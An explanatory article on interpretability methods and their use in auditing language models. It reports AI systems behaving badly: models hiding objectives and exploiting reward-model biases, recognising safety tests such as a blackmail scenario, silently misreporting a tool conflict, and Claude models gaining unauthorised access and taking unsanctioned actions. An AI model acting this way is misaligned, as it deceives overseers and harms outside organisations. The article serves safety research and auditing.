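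In ordinary training text, the latent that most strongly affected misalignment was active mainly on the words of morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, while steering the misaligned models away from it made their answers less so. Further training on a few hundred good examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

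The second steering result is much better evidence than the first. Any model would probably behave badly if steered towards the speech of villains, whether or not fine-tuning works that way. If suppressing the latent reduces misbehaviour that fine-tuning caused, the latent is more likely to be part of the mechanism. But suppressing it would have the same effect if it represented something broader than a persona, such as harmful text in general.

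Finding the direction may not require an SAE. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Removing the direction this gave reduced misalignment, even in models fine-tuned on different data. Nanda also suspects that emergent misalignment has a prominent linear direction and is fairly easy to detect.

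The SAE gave the researchers a clue to what the direction means, which a difference between averages would not have provided. They could look up the training texts on which the latent had been active, and those texts suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. It is still unclear why training on bad advice about cars strengthens a generally villainous character instead of teaching the model only to be wrong about cars. One possibility is that a single existing persona accounts for many bad examples, so strengthening it lowers the loss more easily than learning each error separately.

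### Word-like directions and deliberate reasoning

Global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from psychology and neuroscience, describes the brain as many specialised processes that mostly run unconsciously and in parallel. A few items at a time enter a workspace that all these processes can read from, and those are the items a person can report and reason about. Gurnee and colleagues argue that J-lens directions play a similar role in Claude. J-space is their name for the part of Claude's activations that a few of these directions at a time can account for.

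They tested whether the J-space part of an activation matters more than the rest. For each of many concepts, they recorded the activation when the model was asked to talk about it, subtracted an average over other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to replace its choice with another using either the J-space part or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and in 5% with the remainder.

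On two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest of the concept did so in 28%. The second rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space part at its original value. So most of the effect of swapping the rest came from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read text with lines of similar length and either continued it, stated the length of a line, or gave the first letter of that number when spelled out. All three tasks require the character count, but numbers appeared in the J-lens only for the last two. In one passage, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the stated length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but Claude still broke its lines in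 the same place. Results were similar across 11 passages.

#### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token they removed the 10 most active J-lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks:

| Little or no loss under the heaviest suppression | Fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
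|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

They interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. Dividing the tasks by whether the model has to produce words it was not given fits the table about as well. The model has to do so in every task on the right, while every answer on the left is in the prompt or comes from a short list of options. J-lens directions by definition promote words, so removing them could make words harder to produce even if the reasoning were intact.

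Results on mathematics problems provide some evidence against this alternative. Claude lost much less accuracy when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, even though writing out the working takes many more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace ones the model would otherwise hold in the J-space. The line-length experiment is also hard to explain as a problem with producing words.

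The boundary between automatic and flexible tasks is still vague. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict in advance whether a new task will need the J-space, and they suggest that not needing it could serve as a working definition of "automatic". The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition.

Swaps also didn't work on every kind of question. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

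#### Is it a global workspace?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they also list important differences between the J-space and the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded to some of these points by adding experiments while their paper was still in progress.

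Gurnee and colleagues looked for ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace, by blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this resembles ignition but don't regard ignition as fully demonstrated.

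They also thought that a capacity of about 25 concepts was high, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. In a later test, Claude read lists of unrelated words, and the J-lens showed only about six of the words it had read at any point, with one or two at any single layer. The J-lens showed many more words when they were related. After Claude had read a few words of an 80-word list of animals, the J-lens showed most of the list, including animals Claude had not read yet, so many active directions can represent a single idea.

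Other differences remain:

- The theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents.
- The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity. A transformer passes information through its layers once per token, although it can feed its own output back in as text.
- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of individual conversations, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a sense of a continuous self.

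Gurnee and colleagues tested deliberate control by having Claude read a passage that hinted at a concept, such as France, and then name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the concept's J-lens direction in the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but it made Claude fail about five times as often when it had to name a different one. This is good evidence that the direction does more than prepare a word for output.

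The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he objects that the J-lens picks out whatever a model is disposed to report, so its contents are unsurprisingly reportable. He thinks reasoning and flexible use also follow from reportability. He argues that this can't be wrong as a theory of consciousness and therefore explains little.

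Hoel also questions the division of Claude's layers into an input stage, a workspace and an output stage. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their boundary between the last two was somewhat post hoc. An outside analysis of open models, which Hoel describes as early and not an exact replication, did not find three sharp stages. Nanda's group got an intermediate result on Qwen, finding four or five partly overlapping bands of layers.

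The design of the lens could explain some workspace-like properties. Ostrow and colleagues show that averaging over later positions favours directions whose effects are steady from token to token. The lens would therefore tend to find lasting content, such as the topic of a document, in any model that has it. They also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variance, so the J-space's small share is not in itself evidence of a workspace. They take no position on whether the workspace exists.

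Hoel's objection is serious for claims about consciousness, but it matters less for the narrower finding about reasoning. Claude ignores a changed number when it breaks a line but uses that number when it states the line's length, and the definition of the J-lens does not guarantee this result. Similarly, Nanda finds the evidence compelling for a "cognitive space" that holds intermediate results, but offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

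Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive, but they think the results should modestly raise people's estimate of the chance that language models have experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

### What the interventions settled

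In all five cases, researchers used the tool to come up with an explanation, and the main evidence for it came from an intervention. Some researchers now make this distinction when they report results. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the J-lens only to describe what a model is disposed to say, and does not treat the readings as evidence that the model uses the information.

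However, the interventions often confirmed only part of what the tools had suggested. Li and colleagues' edits showed that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, but they still misunderstood how the model stores it. Patching supported the idea that models share concepts across languages, but didn't establish how closely those concepts are tied to English. Steering showed that a latent affects misalignment, but not that "persona" is the right name for it.

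Even a successful swap can fit two opposite accounts of what a model is doing. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, give the example of two parts of a network that exchange messages. One part stores who holds each object, and the other stores where each person is. When the network is asked where the football is, it could combine the two facts, or the message could already contain the answer, which the second part only passes on. Cutting the connection would damage the network's performance in either case.

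He and Wu solve this by choosing the replacement message so that each possibility would lead to a different answer. In the original situation, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. They replace the message with one from another situation, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

| What the second part does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
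| Passes on a finished answer | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own knowledge of where Bill is | Hospital |

The test was applied to small language models built so that only the message linked their parts. The models answered 98% of the questions that needed both facts. They gave the combined answer in 97% of cases after the swap and in 0.4% without it. The test also distinguished between two other models that differed only in their training data, one of which passed on finished answers while the other combined facts. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same results for both.

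The same idea could make the Dallas experiment more informative. Researchers could take the California component from a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland, and patch it into the Dallas prompt, which asks for a state capital. The model should still answer "Austin" if the component has no effect, "Los Angeles" if the component already contains the answer to the Oakland prompt, and "Sacramento" if the model combines "California" with the request for a capital. A component from another question about capitals couldn't separate the last two possibilities, because the model should answer "Sacramento" in both cases.

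Gurnee and colleagues' swap from France to China partly meets this standard, because one fixed direction changed the answers to several different questions. That direction could still contain a little of each answer, such as "Beijing" and "Asia". The tests by He and Wu mainly used small models built for the purpose, along with one known mechanism in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and did not include Claude.

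## Use in investigating misbehaviour of models

An investigator who has to explain one model's misbehaviour starts with much less information than the researchers in these experiments had, and may not know what the model is hiding or whether it is hiding anything.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing by training a model with a hidden objective and having four teams investigate it without knowing the objective.

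The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired it. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who notices chocolate in odd recipes has found only a symptom of the root cause, which is that the model knows about the biases and exploits them.

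Auditors could get some evidence without looking inside the model. Training had taught the model to conceal its objective when it wrote as the assistant, so auditors could instead have it write the user's next message, or continue a passage that described the assistant in the third person. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the original success rates as 1.2% of samples for the first method and 11.4% for the second. Even at 1.2%, an auditor who drew 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer, though they would still have to recognise it.

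Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder to resist questioning. Both methods then revealed almost nothing. They next used a published SAE for the original Llama to examine the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's replies. One was active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films.

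This is a promising result for an SAE trained on neither the new model nor its documents. But in the original Llama the latent responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual label. The researchers also knew the answer already, and they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

In earlier tests, automated auditors could succeed when their SAE had trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE may work here mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

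*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" on a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and "secretly" and "trick" on another model trained to write malicious code.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Developers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but the model may recognise the test without writing anything about it.

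One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In tests like this, the J-lens sometimes shows words such as "fake" and "fictional". *Verbalizable Representations* reports that ablating the directions for these words can bring out malicious behaviour that Claude had not otherwise shown.

If a model misbehaves more often in tests after researchers ablate a direction for "fake", recognising the test may have been restraining it. As in the amnesic probing experiments, researchers also need to rule out general damage to the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 tests normally and in 12 after the ablation. If ablating unrelated directions of similar strength raises the count to 11, general damage probably explains most of the increase. If the count stays at 2, test awareness is a much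 stronger explanation. Even then, the "fake" direction might also make the model wary of fraud or trickery, and removing it could make the model less careful for that reason.

In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic computed a direction for test awareness by taking the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and subtracting its activations on a matched prompt that didn't say so. To check whether steering along this direction changed the model's awareness of being tested, the researchers needed a way to measure awareness that the model had not put into words.

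### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Like an SAE, it learns by compressing an activation and rebuilding it, but the compressed version is a text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser (AV) receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor (AR) reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

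$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h).$$

Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbaliser has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. At this stage the NLA typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

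Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately, while the reconstructor kept learning from the new descriptions. After training, the NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The reconstruction objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. The verbaliser could write "piano" whenever an activation represented Texas, and the reconstructor could learn to turn "piano" back into that activation, giving a perfect reconstruction from a false description. The initial examples and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model discourage such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in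 the ordinary meaning of the words.

#### Investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Transcripts with four other languages showed the same pattern.

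This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This case is their most convincing because the confirmation did not depend on the NLA.

In another case, the model calculated an answer of 491, but a rigged tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method that traces the effects of SAE latents supported this account. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That conclusion about intent is less certain than the one about the calculation.

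Researchers can also use the reconstructor to intervene by editing a description, rebuilding activations from the original and edited versions, and steering the model with the difference. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the resulting difference, which produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

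The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, which makes the result more convincing. But the underlying behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

#### Measuring test awareness

To measure unspoken test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model check the NLA descriptions for signs that Opus recognised a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions contained such a sign. In the blackmail test, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Opus never mentioned this suspicion in its written reasoning in that transcript.

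Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers therefore made three changes that should affect that belief and checked whether the measure moved as expected:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests instead of ordinary use | Signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from test awareness | More signs or fewer, as expected, on all six tests |
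| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | As many signs or fewer on all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise |

On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never wrote that it was being tested, so the NLA was evidently detecting something that was not in the text. The steering result is the best evidence that what it detected is related to test awareness, because the prompts stayed the same during steering.

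The exact percentages are much less informative. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Because a single description is enough to count a transcript, wrongly counting even one description in 1,000 would mean wrongly counting about 5% of transcripts. Some of the signs were references to a benchmark's format, which a model could recognise without changing its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

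The NLA can also miss test awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected this awareness less often than the model mentioned it in its written responses. The 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

#### Invented detail

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Readers can catch this kind of error by checking the passage, but they have no text against which to check a claim that the model is suspicious or intends to deceive.

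Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted checkable claims from many descriptions and compared them with the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim made reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. The rate of false claims did not fall during training.

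These checks make it reasonable to trust repeated themes more than single details, but they cover only claims about the text. Claims about the model's reasoning could have a different error rate. The verbaliser is a full language model, so, like a complex probe, it may add its own inferences to what the activation contains.

#### Automated audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model from the auditing game, using different combinations of tools. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents. An audit succeeded if it established that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

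| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some audits found the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Early training text only | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More audits succeeded | No reliable gain |

In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that connected them. When the auditor could search only the early training text, it found the invented documents almost immediately and didn't need the NLA. When it could search all the training data, it spent most of its time on the later stages, where it expected to find the problem.

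The NLA started as a copy of the model it was describing, so it inherited what that model had learned about the Oxford study. Even if the activation contained only the chocolate habit, the NLA may have added the explanation from this inherited knowledge. This would hardly matter to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the suspect model either way, but a successful audit does not show that the model was representing the bias at that moment.

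The researchers had also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which may have favoured the NLA, although the SAE could have benefited too. The results also depended on the choice of layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific habits but never the reward-model biases behind them, so an auditor using that layer would have missed the root cause.

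Auditors may not always need a tool that has to be trained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the individual neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

### Investigations of real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines behaviour that nobody had planted. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

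Anthropic found these cases by searching text. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This review found no other case as serious.

NLAs would need far too much compute for a search on this scale. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing 50 activations in each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take about 230 billion tokens. Even for a single transcript, applying an NLA to every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Probes and SAEs need little enough compute to run more widely, but someone has to know which probe or latent to watch.

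Activation-based tools are more useful once a search has found a suspicious transcript. Investigators can run the stored text through the same model and read the activations just before the harmful action. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. He says Anthropic's interpretability team put significant effort into these four incidents and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

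Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also faults the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The transcript alone may not be enough to identify motivated reasoning. A model might write that a target is simulated because it has concluded so, or because this gives it a reason to continue. If a lens showed "real" just before the model attacked, that would be evidence against an honest mistake, but it would not be decisive, because the word could also appear while the model was considering and rejecting the possibility that the target was real. Investigators could ablate the direction for "real", or replay the episode with clearer evidence that the target was real and check whether the model stopped.

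### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into understandable components and explaining how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

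One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking internally, a tool that reads activations can be worth using even if it makes frequent errors, because the text may contain no sign of misbehaviour.

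The change means that, for now, the team will judge its tools more by whether they help an investigator than by how completely they account for a model's activations. It does not show that full decomposition is impossible.

### Leads and clean results

A reading from one of these tools is most useful when it points to something an investigator can check in another way. The NLA readings about Russian led investigators to faulty training data, and the persona latent in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment led to steering experiments. Checking a wrong reading wastes some time, but an unchecked one could become the official explanation of an incident. A fluent paragraph from an NLA may be more persuasive than a list of latents without being more accurate.

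A result that shows no sign of misbehaviour is harder to use, because the tool may have missed something. A model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of the trigger for a hidden behaviour, which an NLA might miss even if another method could detect it. A model can also appear safe from its outputs while keeping a dangerous ability. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

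A clean result should be more reassuring when the audit is more likely to catch a real problem. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 90% of hidden objectives, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches 50%, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it catches 10%, to about 9%.

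Developers can estimate the detection rate by auditing models they have deliberately made dangerous. Anthropic has run another blind auditing game with three models trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. Anthropic did not train any of them to evade the audit or make their sabotage hard to detect, so an audit that caught all three could still miss a model that had learned to do so.

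## Methods meant to avoid these costs

Lenses, probes, SAEs and NLAs all leave the trained model unchanged and add a tool to interpret it. Some researchers would rather do without the added tool. The company Guide Labs trains models to predict through named concepts, OpenAI has trained models with very few connections, and several groups now argue that ordinary models have neurons that can be interpreted directly.

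### Training a model with named concepts

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. It generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64, instead of writing one token at a time. Between its last layer and its unembedding is a concept module, which splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

In the first sum, $K_i$ is the direction for a labelled concept and $k_i$ is its activity, between 0 and 1. There are 33,732 of these, with names such as "Fire behavior and resistance". The second sum covers 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder. Because the unembedding is linear, the score of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

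$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the token's row in the unembedding. If a "Texas" concept had an activity of 0.8 and $K_i \cdot W_y$ were 2.5 for "Austin", the concept would contribute exactly 2 points to that word's score. After the last stage of training, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active on a token.

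The sum is exact because the remainder is whatever the concepts miss, so the module passes on the same $h$ that it received. An SAE on the last layer would also give an exact sum if its reconstruction error counted as a term. Steerling-8B differs in its training. Guide Labs trained the model and the module together and randomly dropped the remainder to keep the model from relying on it too much. For much of the training, Guide Labs also often replaced the module's predictions of which concepts were present with the correct labels.

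Those labels came from an automated pipeline. A Mistral language model tagged 44 million short passages, an algorithm grouped the tags into clusters, and the Mistral model named the clusters. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus. The labels show which concepts occur in a passage, but not at which word.

#### The price in capability

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, average 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. These models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gap does not measure how much the concepts reduce performance.

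Comparing pairs of smaller models that are identical except for the concept module gives a better estimate of the module's penalty. Guide Labs did this and found a small penalty that did not grow with compute. But the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute. The module also makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling-8B's. This larger share exaggerates the penalty at small sizes, which could hide a penalty that grows slowly with scale.

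#### How much passes through the labels

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction the concepts account for with

$$\frac{|\text{labelled}|+|\text{unlabelled}|}{|\text{labelled}|+|\text{unlabelled}|+|\text{remainder}|},$$

where each term is that part's total contribution to a token's score. Steerling-8B averages 0.876. This figure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so it does not show how much of a prediction passes through concepts with names.

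Using absolute values can also overstate the concepts' contribution. Suppose the labelled concepts add 4 points to a score, the unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. The measure is then 8/9, or about 0.89, although the concepts cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the remainder.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no remainder and forced every prediction through the concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Dropping the remainder lowered accuracy on one benchmark from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%, so the company kept the remainder.

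#### When a label leaves something out

A concept's name can be incomplete even when its contribution is exactly right. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. If its direction adds 2 points to "goal" and 1 point to "he", both numbers in the sum are correct, but a reader who sees only the name "sports" will not expect the effect on "he".

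To test the names, the company showed nine people lists of words typical of the texts that carried each of 100 concept labels. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. For 34 of the concepts, people also rated candidate names without knowing who had written them. They gave the pipeline's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the texts, but it does not test what information the model's own concepts carry.

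The other test does examine the model. It takes the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most and has a language model rate how well they match the concept's name. Steerling-8B averages 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that the tokens mostly fit, with minor noise, and 3 means that many are off-topic. The ratings came from the same Mistral model that had named the concepts, and Guide Labs made all of these measurements itself.

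Interventions are not fully predictable either. The exact sum covers edits inside the module, but the company steers by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers. After the main training run, some of the less common concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers steered towards them, so the researchers trained the model to respond to steering. In a shorter run that isolated the effect of this training, the average score for expressing the chosen concept barely changed (1.21 to 1.24 out of 2), but the score for fluency and coherence rose from 0.99 to 1.14.

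Subtracting a concept can also make unrelated words more likely. When the researchers subtracted a publishing concept, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, but words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this by subtracting only the concept's positive contributions.

The sum also covers only the model's last step. On the Dallas prompt, it could show which concepts raised the score of "Austin", but not whether the earlier layers used Texas to reach them. Guide Labs says it does not claim to make every neuron and attention head understandable.

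Fixing the library in advance removes one source of disagreement because every training run has the same labelled concepts, though the unlabelled ones may still differ. But the contested choices are then made earlier, when they are harder to revise. Most of the labels describe the topic of a text, and 38% of the concepts fall under science. Only about 8 labels concern alignment, so an auditor looking for deception may find no suitable label and have to search the unlabelled concepts, much as with an SAE.

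### Training a model with few connections

OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025) uses a different method, which needs no list of concepts. The researchers forced nearly all of a small transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do a given task when everything else was held at its average value.

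One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit is small enough for a person to check every connection.

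Across a set of simple tasks like this one, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss. Mistakes in an explanation are easier to catch in a smaller circuit, because researchers can delete each of a few dozen connections by hand and compare the result with their explanation, which they could not do for thousands.

The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability, a much larger overhead than a concept module adds. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. It is therefore unclear whether a capable sparse model would have small circuits for harder behaviour such as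 deception.

The researchers also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary model, so that people could learn about the ordinary model by studying the sparse one. If this worked, developers would not have to retrain the ordinary model. But the original worry about post-hoc tools would return, because the sparse model might compute the answer differently from the ordinary one.

### Reading the neurons a model already has

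A neuron in an MLP computes one number, $a_j$, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j(h)\, w_j.$$

There is more reason to expect meaning in a single neuron than in a single coordinate of the residual stream. The nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes the model's behaviour, while rotating the residual stream does not. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if the vector is rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise before the ReLU and rotated back afterwards, the result is (1, −1).

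Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs may have missed this advantage. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that previous work used the MLP's output, where the vectors $w_j$ have already mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons' own activations, circuits became about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with SAEs by using a better method to estimate each neuron's importance, which changes the derivatives in much the same way as the R-lens.

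Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form, such as "are" after "the parents". Keeping about 200 neurons and fixing the others at their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form. Fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons can change the model's answer. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, since they are part of the model. But the verb tests used short sentences built from four templates, and most behaviour an auditor would investigate is much more complex.

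#### The case against superposition

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes a much broader claim. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to produce some of the early evidence for superposition, which he now thinks he and others misread. (The essay, from October 2026, calls itself a working hypothesis.)

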